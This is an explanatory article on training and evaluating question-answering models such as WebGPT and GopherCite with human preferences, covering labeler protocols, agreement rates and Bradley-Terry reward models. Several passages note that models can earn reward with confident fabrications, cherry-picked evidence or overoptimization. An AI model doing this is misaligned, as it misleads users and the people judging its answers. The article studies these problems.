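# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for factual question answering, and its evaluation by human preference

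## The task, the systems and the 56% result

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of what it writes. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. For question answering, people choose the better of two answers to the same question, and training then makes the model more likely to give the sort of answer they choose. Developers often evaluate the model in a similar way, by counting how often people prefer its answers to those from another model or a person. OpenAI used human preferences for both training and evaluation on factual questions in 2021 with WebGPT. The London laboratory DeepMind followed in 2022 with GopherCite.

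### Long-form question answering

Both systems do long-form question answering, which means answering open questions that need a paragraph or more rather than a name or a number. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024), a survey of question-answering datasets, gives "How does my car engine work?" as an example. Two good answers to that question may share almost no phrases, and a single answer can be right for four sentences and wrong in the fifth.

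Most of the questions come from ELI5, a dataset that Fan, Jernite and colleagues (*ELI5*, 2019) built from about 270,000 threads of the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The answers average 130 words, according to *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading* (2022). Fan and colleagues found that labelers (people paid to judge answers) preferred the human answer to their best model's in over 86% of cases. The dataset was still in use in 2025, when *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* took 10,444 training and 1,056 test questions from it.

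### Why fluent answers contain falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the statistics of its training text. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. Now use the model as a classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and test this rule on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. Write $\mathrm{err}$ for the share of errors in what the model generates and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for the share of statements that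 the rule misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the probability that the model and the training text give to the statements above the threshold. For birthdays the fraction is tiny, since everybody has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after pretraining. So a model that cannot separate true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones. A rule of thumb follows. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. (A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors at all, but it would be a hopeless model of the text.)

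Later training could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think the usual grading discourages this, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random therefore scores 1/365 of a point more on average than abstaining.

Sources disagree about whether training on human preferences makes models more factual. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that labelers often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a fabrication can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF reduced falsehoods such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These findings may well be compatible. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes imitative falsehoods, which a model repeats because its training rewards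 repeating them, from falsehoods that arise when a model fails at what its training asks, such as an invented date. RLHF could reduce imitative falsehoods, such as common misconceptions, without reducing the other kind. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Even if the proof is correct, it does not establish how often a model errs on the questions people actually ask.

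### The failure of automatic scoring

One remedy is to let the model look things up, and by 2021 several systems did. To test whether this helped, researchers usually scored the paragraph-length answers with ROUGE-L, which rates an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a human-written reference answer. The words must appear in the same order but need not be adjacent.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that topped the public ELI5 leaderboard and then took their own success apart. They gave ROUGE-L some texts that answer nothing, and also some real human answers:

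| Text that ROUGE-L scored | Score on ELI5 validation questions |
|---|---|
| A random answer from the training set | 16.2 |
| RAG, an earlier system that retrieves documents | 16.1 |
| The question itself, five times over | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| The system of Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 |

Repeating the question scored higher on the metric than a real system did, and the new system scored higher than human answers. But when Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers the new system's answer beside the longest human one, the volunteers chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, and called the rest ties.

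The researchers also found a more serious problem. When they replaced the documents their system had retrieved with random paragraphs from Wikipedia, the score barely changed (24.2 against 24.4). Volunteers also had trouble telling the two sets of answers apart. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, which partly explains how a system could do well without using its sources.

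Krishna and colleagues concluded that human evaluation was necessary but acknowledged that it was difficult. Their volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, spent about two minutes on each pair. They often did not know the subject and found it hard to assess correctness, especially when answers were partly right. Nakano and colleagues cite the failure of ROUGE-L as their reason for making human comparisons the main metric. *Towards Robust Evaluation* still listed ROUGE as the measure for ELI5 in 2024. Human comparison had a known weakness, because readers can notice that an answer strays from the question without knowing the subject, but they usually need some knowledge of it to spot a false claim.

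### The parts of the method

A demonstration is a record of a person, the demonstrator, researching and writing an answer with the same tools as the model. Behavior cloning is training a model to imitate demonstrations. A comparison is one labeler's judgment of which of two answers to the same question is better, or that they are equal. The preference rate is the share of comparisons one side wins, with a tie counted as half a win. Counting ties this way, Krishna and colleagues' system had a preference rate of 23% against human answers.

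Developers use comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts which answer people will prefer. Optimization means raising that score. Reinforcement learning does this by adjusting the policy, the model that produces the answers. Best-of-n samples n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Overoptimization occurs when either method keeps raising the score while people's opinion of the answers stalls or drops. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons, nearly all on ELI5 questions.

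### WebGPT

WebGPT is OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with a text-only web browser. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At each step, the model receives a summary containing the question, the passages it has quoted, its past actions, the part of the page in view and the number of actions left, and it responds with one command. The summary is its only memory of earlier steps.

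Nakano and colleagues print one such summary, for the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" Four actions lie behind it:

- `Search`, with the words "how to train crows to bring you gifts", sent the query to Microsoft's Bing and brought up a page of results.
- `Click` opened one of them, "Gifts From Crows", on a site called Outside My Window.
- `Quote` saved a passage which claims that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans. The browser stored it with the page's title and domain.
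- `Back` returned to the results.

The summary stops there, with 96 actions left and a blank for the next action. Another result now in view, from a pet website, advises readers who are moving house to make friends with the crows in their new neighborhood.

From this point the model can follow that link, scroll, search the page for a phrase with `Find in page`, jump to the top or run another search. Browsing ends when the model issues `End: Answer`, runs out of actions or reaches the maximum total length of quotes. A separate command rejects a question as nonsense or controversial and skips the answer. Otherwise, if there is at least one quote, the model receives the question and the quotes and writes its answer from them. It no longer has the pages, so it can use information it didn't quote only if GPT-3 had already learned it in pretraining.

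Because the questions came from Reddit, the browser hid all results from Reddit and Quora. It also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer. Demonstrators used a graphical version of the same browser, with essentially the same information and commands, so their answers are a natural comparison for the model's.

### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that sends the user's question to Google Search once, unchanged, and takes the top documents. A 280-billion-parameter language model then reads a long stretch of one document at a time and produces a short claim, the document's title and a quotation. On a question about the *Scooby-Doo* cartoons, the claim is "A Great Dane dog" and the quotation is a sentence about the series that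 mentions the talking Great Dane. While the model is producing the quotation, the software can restrict it to text that occurs word for word in the document, which stops the model from inventing a quote but not from picking a misleading one. The system generates several answers from the different documents and returns the one that its reward model scores highest.

Menick and colleagues used no demonstrations. They prompted the untrained model with a few examples, had it generate tens of thousands of candidate answers, and kept about 5,000 that people judged to be good. Their labelers compared pairs of answers and also judged whether each answer was plausible and supported. An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in conversation, and supported if the quotation is enough to convince the labeler that the whole answer is true. (WebGPT's labelers also accepted common knowledge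 as support.) The best versions gave answers that were both plausible and supported on 80% of a set of 115 short factual questions and 67% of a set of 121 ELI5 questions. Because the sets were small, each figure has a margin of six or seven points either way. These figures can't be compared with WebGPT's 56%, because they are not preference rates.

### The 56% result

In December 2021 OpenAI reported that people preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time, and that the two sets of answers had "a similar level of factual accuracy". People preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

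One test question, which Nakano and colleagues picked at random, was why people decided that certain words were "bad". WebGPT's answer is a tidy paragraph that follows a Vermont Public Radio page closely, at times almost word for word. The demonstrator wrote about obscenity law and then the history of particular slurs. The top Reddit reply recommends a podcast. A labeler could easily prefer WebGPT's answer to the Reddit reply, but could reasonably choose either WebGPT's answer or the demonstrator's.

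Nakano and colleagues attribute the preference for the model's answers to human feedback, because they would not expect a model that only imitates its demonstrators to be preferred over them more than 50% of the time. They allow that it still might be, if imitation smooths out the demonstrators' lapses. The winning model used behavior cloning and best-of-64 selection, without reinforcement learning, so imitation, the reward model and the number of attempts share the credit. It is also unclear which qualities of the answers the labelers were responding to.

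The 56% figure depends on who the labelers were, what instructions they had, how many questions they judged and how good the demonstrators' answers were.

The labelers who compared WebGPT's answers with the demonstrators' judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge backed each claim, and did not have to research independently whether it was true. For instance, the demonstrator's answer about bad words repeats a claim from Dictionary.com that a certain racist comparison goes back "hundreds of centuries", which would place its origin in the Stone Age. The quoted passage does contain the claim, so a labeler who trusted the site could have marked it as supported.

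## How people compare two answers

### WebGPT's comparison task

Deciding whether a source backs a claim was only part of what WebGPT's labelers did. Nakano and colleagues wanted comparisons to be as unambiguous as possible, so they divided each one into seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or if nobody should answer it. A flag ends the comparison.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
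3. Rate how trustworthy each reference is, if the answer relies on it.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on the amount of unsupported and irrelevant information, on how useful the information is at each level of support, and on coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and rate which answer is more useful overall.

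The ratings in steps 6 and 7 use a five-point scale: "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better".

Suppose an answer to the crow question includes the claim from Outside My Window about the only animals known to give gifts. In step 3, the labeler decides how much to trust that site. In step 4, the labeler marks the claim as supported if the site seems reliable enough, and probably also marks it as not very relevant, since it doesn't help anyone train a crow. A paragraph can easily contain half a dozen such claims, and the labeler has to check both answers.

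For the overall rating, Nakano and colleagues told labelers to use their best judgment but gave them a rough order of priorities. Labelers were to consider first whether the answer contained unsupported information, and second whether it answered the core question. After these came any additional helpful information, coherence and citation errors, and finally the amount of irrelevant information, which could move up the list in extreme cases. Labelers who followed this order strictly would prefer a fully supported answer that missed the core question to a good answer with one unsupported sentence. Presumably they didn't follow it that strictly, and the instruction to use their judgment allowed them not to.

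For most of the project, labelers had to complete every step in 10% of comparisons and only the overall rating in the rest. Towards the end, the researchers removed the question flags, which they felt labelers overused, and required ratings for unsupported information and coherence in every comparison.

Training used only the overall rating, with "much better" and "better" merged. Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not make it significantly more accurate. So when a labeler marked a sentence as unsupported, this could affect training only by changing the labeler's overall rating.

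### Judging support instead of researching the truth

Nakano and colleagues did not ask labelers to do independent research because they thought it would be difficult and subjective. Claims can be technical or vague, and checking them often takes expertise even with a search engine. Comparing a claim with a passage is much easier, and clear rules for it are easier to write. According to Nakano and colleagues, clearer rules make labelers agree more often, so training needs fewer comparisons.

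To compare WebGPT's answers with Reddit's, the researchers removed WebGPT's references and hired new labelers, who had to find the evidence themselves. The researchers told them to look up any claim that wasn't obvious to them and warned them that answers might contain subtle errors or fabrications.

However, training with references rewards a model for citing whatever labelers find convincing, even if it is not a fair sample of the evidence. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that several other studies have failed to replicate. A labeler who reads only a quotation from the first study has no way of knowing about the others. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this selection in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions in a question, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models. They suggest debate as one remedy, in which models learn to find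 evidence both for and against a claim.

Some true claims are also hard to support with a quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would need a list of every president's occupations. WebGPT's labelers could have accepted that claim as common knowledge, but GopherCite's could not. Under either set of rules, a source can also support a false claim.

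Labelers also have to decide which sources to trust. Nakano and colleagues describe their rules for this as difficult judgment calls and say they do not expect everyone to agree with them. WebGPT did not seem to learn much of the nuance in these rules.

### WebGPT's labelers and how often they agreed

Fifty-six contractors produced WebGPT's demonstrations and comparisons. Nakano and colleagues found ten of them through the freelance site Upwork and the other 46 through the data-labeling company Surge AI. The ten from Upwork supplied about a quarter of the data. Most of the 56 had at least an undergraduate degree. New contractors did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. After the trial, the researchers paid them by the hour rather than by the task, which removed one reason to rush.

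Each comparison took about 10 minutes, so all 21,500 took roughly 3,600 hours. Krishna and colleagues' volunteers had spent about two minutes on each pair. The top five contractors supplied about half of the data, so if one of them had an unusual taste in answers, it could affect roughly a tenth of the dataset.

To measure agreement, the researchers judged about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to all labelers. A pair that only one of two people called equal counted as half an agreement. Labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time, so 73% is slightly less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

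A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Ignore ties, and suppose that every pair has a better answer which each labeler independently picks with probability $p$. Two labelers then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 ,$$

which equals 0.73 when $p$ is about 0.84. If the researchers had always picked the better answer, labelers should have agreed with them about 84% of the time. The actual figure was 74%. So either the researchers were about as fallible as the labelers, or many pairs had no clearly better answer. In neither case would clearer instructions have removed all of the disagreement.

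### GopherCite's two questions

GopherCite's labelers answered yes or no to whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, and then said which answer they preferred. Menick and colleagues told them that the answers came from an untrustworthy model and to use only what was on the screen, without searching Google. The screen showed the source's title and the quotation, but not the web address.

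Labelers can mark an answer as supported by its quotation but not plausible, or the reverse. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. Labelers marked this answer as supported because the quotation contained the claim, but not as plausible, since it explains nothing. Another question was about a West Yorkshire town on the River Aire with a rugby league team. GopherCite answered Castleford, which fits. Labelers marked this answer as plausible but not supported, presumably because the quotation mentioned the rugby team but not the county or the river.

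Labelers were instructed to prefer an answer that passed both tests over one that did not. Otherwise they could choose freely, but were advised that answers were better if they were helpful, required less reading or were in natural English. To call a tie, a labeler had to specify whether both answers were good, both were bad or the labeler was unsure. Labelers also had to justify their choices in at least seven words.

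This rule is more rigid than WebGPT's list of priorities, and it was easier to apply because GopherCite's answers were short and had a single quotation. A labeler who knew that an answer was false had to mark it as not supported, whatever the quotation. But in the printed instructions for answers with Wikipedia quotations, Menick and colleagues also told labelers to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. These rules conflict whenever a labeler knows that Wikipedia is wrong.

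Menick and colleagues selected their labelers mainly by how often they agreed with the researchers. They recruited people in the UK who had English as their first language and at least an undergraduate degree, and gave the first 100 of them 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. To join the regular pool, a labeler had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time on plausibility, on support and on preference. Of the 100, 24 did. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113.

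Twenty comparisons give a rather imprecise measure of how often someone agrees with the researchers. If all of them counted, 85% means 17 out of 20, and someone who agrees with the researchers on 80% of preferences in the long run would get at least 17 about 41% of the time. Passing on plausibility and support as well is harder. The researchers had also turned away most of the people who judged differently from them, which limits what one can infer from any later agreement within the pool.

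This pool supplied all of GopherCite's training comparisons and judged its answers to the short factual questions. Three people judged each answer, and the majority decided. For the ELI5 questions, Menick and colleagues brought in new labelers, who only had to get three out of four easy practice questions right instead of meeting the 85% bar. Six of them judged each answer. GopherCite's scores on the two sets therefore come from different kinds of labelers as well as different kinds of questions.

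### How often labelers notice factual errors

Two labelers can prefer the same answer while both overlooking a false date in it, so agreement between labelers does not show that they notice errors. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3, but did not test this directly because labelers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. WebGPT's false statements were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. To catch one, a labeler had to compare the answer closely with the quotations, but marking individual claims was usually optional.

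Researchers can measure how well people catch errors by planting some. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write two answers to each of 100 prompts that call for factual detail. They asked for five sentences on 80 of the prompts and eight on the other 20. They then changed one to three facts, such as a number, a name or a date, in one answer of each pair, while trying to keep the style the same. They corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer. Three labelers without special expertise compared every pair.

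One pair is about the architecture of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The first answer puts the number of stories at nine, and the second puts it at eight, which is correct. The model wrote the two answers separately, so they also differ in ways unrelated to planted errors. For example, only the first mentions annual visitor numbers, and only the second mentions that Giovanni di Simone may have contributed to the construction. A labeler who does not know the tower has little reason to single out the number of stories from the other differences.

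On average, labelers judged 18% of comparisons to be ties, and when they chose an answer, they chose the more accurate one about 77% of the time. Roughly 63% of all judgments therefore favored the more accurate answer and 19% the less accurate one. Some of the correct choices must have been luck. If labelers who missed the error were equally likely to choose either answer, then about 19% of judgments were lucky correct choices, and labelers found the error in only about 44% of cases (63 minus 19). This estimate is crude because differences in style or content could also have swayed labelers toward either answer.

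These figures can't be applied directly to WebGPT. Its labelers had references, detailed instructions and about ten minutes for each pair, all of which should help. But a slip in paraphrasing might be harder to notice than a wrong number.

Findeis and colleagues also gave the pairs to AI judges, which are language models that do the labeler's job. With a simple prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the more accurate answer 63% of the time. When it could check individual facts by web search, this rose to 81%, above the human labelers' rate. With a more elaborate prompt, which included having GPT-4o write its own answer first, it reached 78% without search and 80% with it, so much of the improvement didn't require search. Findeis and colleagues suggest that limited time and fatigue may have contributed to the human labelers' errors.

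### Whether expertise helps

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines how expertise affects people's judgments of AI-written reports on computer science that cite the literature. It measures how far experts agree with an AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reports contained no planted errors, so the study does not measure whether experts catch more errors than non-experts.

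Five labelers, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, ranked reports three at a time, and each ranking gave three pairs. In the "near-expert" condition, four of them each chose five existing questions close to their own field, which gave 20 questions and 60 pairs. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five each wrote five questions on subjects they knew intimately, which gave 25 questions and 75 pairs. Four labelers therefore took part in both conditions, which differ in how well the labelers knew the subject of the question.

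The labelers also rated particular qualities of each report. Their agreement with the AI judge was as follows:

| What labelers judged | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Coverage of what the answer should include | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance of the passages | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Whether citations fully support each claim | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Whether each citation is relevant to its claim | 50.0% | 50.7% |

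Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert, but the evidence is weak. The gap in overall preference is 7.7 points, and its standard error would be about 8.4 points even if all pairs were independent. They are not, because each ranking produces three pairs. On relevance, the deep experts agreed with the judge more than the near-experts did. The two conditions also used different questions, and one of the AI systems was different. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small.

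In a follow-up, the labelers went back over 151 cases in which they had disagreed with the AI judge about relevance, and could read its reasoning where this was available. In both conditions they kept their own judgment about 15–17% of the time. But near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's view, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective ($p = 0.004$). The near-experts may have learned something from the explanations, or they may have known too little to see flaws in the explanations.

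In another check, 15 researchers judged whether the cited excerpts supported 80 claims from the reports. They agreed with the AI judge 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. When they disagreed, the researchers were stricter 85% of the time. People and models can apply different standards for what counts as support, even though checking a claim against a passage may be easier than researching it.

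Experts often disagree with each other, too. Hwang and colleagues had two labelers judge each of 600 pairs on randomly assigned questions. The labelers spent 45 to 50 minutes on every three reports and gave the same verdict 55.0% of the time. This is lower than the 73% for WebGPT, but Hwang and colleagues counted it as a full disagreement when one labeler called a tie and the other had a preference. With half credit for such cases, the figure would be between 55% and 77.5%, so it is unclear which group agreed more.

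The agreement rate also depends on which reports people compare. The experts agreed 73.1% of the time when comparing two systems of very different quality, but only 55.3% of the time when comparing the two best systems. WebGPT's 73% must also depend on how different the answers in its 100 test comparisons were. Labelers will probably agree less as answers become more similar in quality, even if they are just as careful.

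The experts disagreed partly because they valued different things. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to relevance and to whether the citations fully supported the claims. Two such experts could find the same faults in a pair of reports and still prefer different reports.

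## How comparisons become a reward score

A labeler compares only two answers at a time, but a reward model has to score any answer. WebGPT and GopherCite both used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to turn comparisons into scores.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of two answers to the same question. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeler prefers A is

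$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} .$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 0.7 and the model predicts that 67% of labelers will prefer A. Elo ratings in chess work the same way on a different scale.

Training compares these predictions with what labelers chose. Let $t$ be 1 if the labeler preferred A, 0 if the labeler preferred B and ½ for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for the comparison is

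$$L = -\,t \log P(A \succ B) - (1-t)\log\bigl(1 - P(A \succ B)\bigr) .$$

In the example, the loss is 0.40 if A wins, 1.10 if B wins, and 0.75, the average of the two, if they tie. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score difference is $P(A \succ B) - t$, so a win for A widens the gap between the scores, a tie narrows it, and a win for B narrows it about four times as strongly as a tie.

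The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both wouldn't change it. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of the scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Since labelers always compare answers to the same question, no comparison directly shows whether a good answer about crows should score higher than a good answer about car engines. But Menick and colleagues had GopherCite reply "I don't know" whenever its answer scored below a single threshold used for all questions, and found that this worked well. Their reward model also learned to judge answers individually, which may have helped.

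### The reward models of WebGPT and GopherCite

Nakano and colleagues started WebGPT's reward model from the behavior-cloned model. They removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation into probabilities for the next piece of text, and trained the network to output one number instead. The reward model takes the question, the answer and the quoted references as input.

The researchers had originally collected many of the comparisons to evaluate models and tune settings, and reused them to avoid wasting data. The answers therefore came from models of several sizes, trained in several ways, though mostly from the largest. One pass through about 16,000 comparisons was enough to train the final reward models, and the researchers used the other 5,500 or so only for evaluation.

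Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it predicted the labeler's choice, by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling its parameters raised it by about 0.4 points. If both trends held, the model would need about 23 times as many parameters to match the gain from doubling the data. But at ten minutes per comparison, labelers would need about 2,700 hours to make another 16,000 comparisons. The gains must also level off eventually, because labelers often disagree. If each labeler picks the better answer 84% of the time, as in the earlier estimate, even a reward model that always identified the better answer would predict only 84% of their choices.

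GopherCite's reward model was much smaller than the model that wrote the answers, with 7 billion parameters against 280 billion. It trained on 33,242 pairs:

| Source of the questions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions (short factual questions) | 17,954 |
| FEVER (a fact-checking dataset) | 5,817 |
| ELI5 | 5,338 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 3,856 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 277 |

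Labelers compared the answers in every group except FEVER. FEVER consists of claims that people made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Each claim is marked as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. Menick and colleagues turned these claims into artificial comparisons. For example, a language model produced the question "Who is Roman Atwood?" from the claim "Roman Atwood is a content creator". The two answers were the claim and its negation, and the FEVER verdict determined which was preferred. Other pairs gave the same answer twice, once with the proper quotation and once with random sentences. The researchers judged 50 of the artificial pairs themselves and agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time.

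These pairs were meant to make the reward model better at checking whether a quotation supports an answer. For a similar purpose, the reward model also learned to predict whether labelers would judge each answer both supported and plausible. Training minimized the average of the loss on this prediction and the preference loss. When both answers in a pair are bad, the comparison shows only which one is better, while the prediction loss also teaches the reward model that both are bad.

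Neither reward model receives the full web page. Menick and colleagues left it out so that their reward model would score answers using the same evidence a user sees. But if a quotation stops just before a sentence that contradicts it, neither the labeler nor the reward model can detect the contradiction.

### What a single score leaves out

Liu and colleagues print a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The question is who the South African president is. One model's whole answer is "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking the latest sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct, but the choice alone doesn't show whether they preferred it for the name, the full sentences or the advice. A reward model trained on this comparison could learn to reward any of the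 three. Separating them would take other comparisons, such as one between a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

WebGPT's labelers recorded some of their reasons and how strongly they preferred an answer, but training used neither. So the gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much better they think it is. This matters for errors that are hard to notice. In Findeis and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, the more accurate answer was preferred about 72% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.9 points in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that 90% of labelers slightly prefer answers with a clearer layout, which corresponds to 2.2 points. If the two effects add up, a clearly laid out answer with a planted error would score 1.3 points higher than an accurate answer with a less clear layout, even if every labeler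 who noticed the error thought it far more important than layout.

Nakano and colleagues tried training WebGPT's reward model to predict the other ratings as well, but this did not significantly improve its predictions of the overall rating. Their result leaves open whether separate predictions would have helped to distinguish accurate answers from well-presented ones. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) makes a theoretical case for training on both comparisons and separate ratings. It proves that reducing the error in predicted ratings also lowers an upper limit on how often the reward model puts two answers in the wrong order. Lowering this limit does not guarantee fewer mistakes, so the proof is compatible with WebGPT's result. Other methods keep a separate reward for accuracy instead of including it in the overall score.

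### What the model assumes about labelers

The Bradley-Terry model puts all answers to a question on one scale, so it makes testable predictions. If two thirds of labelers prefer answer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, the odds are 2 to 1 in each comparison. Multiplying them gives odds of 4 to 1, so the model predicts that 80% of labelers will prefer A to C.

The Bradley-Terry model also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles occur when different qualities decide different comparisons. They can also arise when every labeler is consistent. Suppose one labeler ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same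 score, as if nobody had a preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a similar effect in choices made by language models, where mixing several consistent orderings produces cycles.

Some alternatives to scoring each answer separately allow cycles, in which people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses one of these, the General Preference Model, which scores a pair of answers together. It is unclear how common cycles are among answers to factual questions.

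A more important assumption is that labelers are interchangeable. As *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) puts it, the model treats all labelers as identical and every comparison as equally noisy. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between labelers can bias the reward. A common correction gives each labeler a reliability parameter $\beta$:

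$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\bigr) .$$

With the scores from the first example, a labeler with $\beta = 2$ prefers A 80% of the time, and one with $\beta = 0.5$ prefers it 59% of the time. Training then gives more weight to the choices of reliable labelers.

This helps if some labelers are careless, but it can backfire if they differ in knowledge. If only a few labelers notice subtle errors, their choices won't match the scores that fit everyone else's choices, and they may get a low $\beta$ even though they are right. Liu and colleagues also note that the same person can be reliable on some kinds of questions and unreliable on others. Some newer methods let $\beta$ vary with the type of question or the labeler's background, and others fit a separate reward for each person or group.

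### When labelers value different things

A reliability parameter cannot resolve disagreement about what makes an answer good. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a labeler's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity or priorities. They prove that when hidden context is present, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average preference rate against the other candidates.

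Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the loss is as low as possible, every answer $y$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{average}_z\, \sigma(r_y - r_z) \;=\; \operatorname{average}_z\, P(y \succ z) ,$$

where $z$ runs over the candidates and $P(y \succ z)$ is the actual share of labelers who prefer $y$. The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side increases with $r_y$, so answers with higher Borda counts must have higher scores.

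This can produce surprising results. Suppose 60% of labelers care most about support and the other 40% want a short answer above all. There are three candidates: a long, fully supported answer, a short one with one unsupported sentence, and a short one with several. The first group ranks them in that order. The second group ranks the long answer last and otherwise prefers fewer unsupported sentences. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the scores come out as follows (setting the first to zero):

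| Answer | Average preference rate against the other two | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Long, fully supported | 60% | 0 |
| Short, one unsupported sentence | 70% | 0.31 |
| Short, several unsupported sentences | 20% | −1.24 |

The answer with one unsupported sentence gets the highest score because all the labelers prefer it to the third answer. The model predicts that 58% of labelers would prefer the answer with the unsupported sentence to the fully supported one, but only 40% do. Without the third answer, the fully supported answer would have the highest score.

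Rankings can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data. Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies of an answer, which language models produce often, can also shift the scores. They also describe how taking a majority vote on each pair before training makes answers rank by how many others they beat. In the example, this would put the fully supported answer first. Menick and colleagues reduced their ratings to majority votes, but labelers' conflicting choices can push WebGPT's scores in both directions.

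The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. WebGPT's reward model had 16,000 comparisons spread over many questions and had to generalize from one question to another, so its scores would only approximate the Borda count. The example shows what can go wrong even with perfect data.

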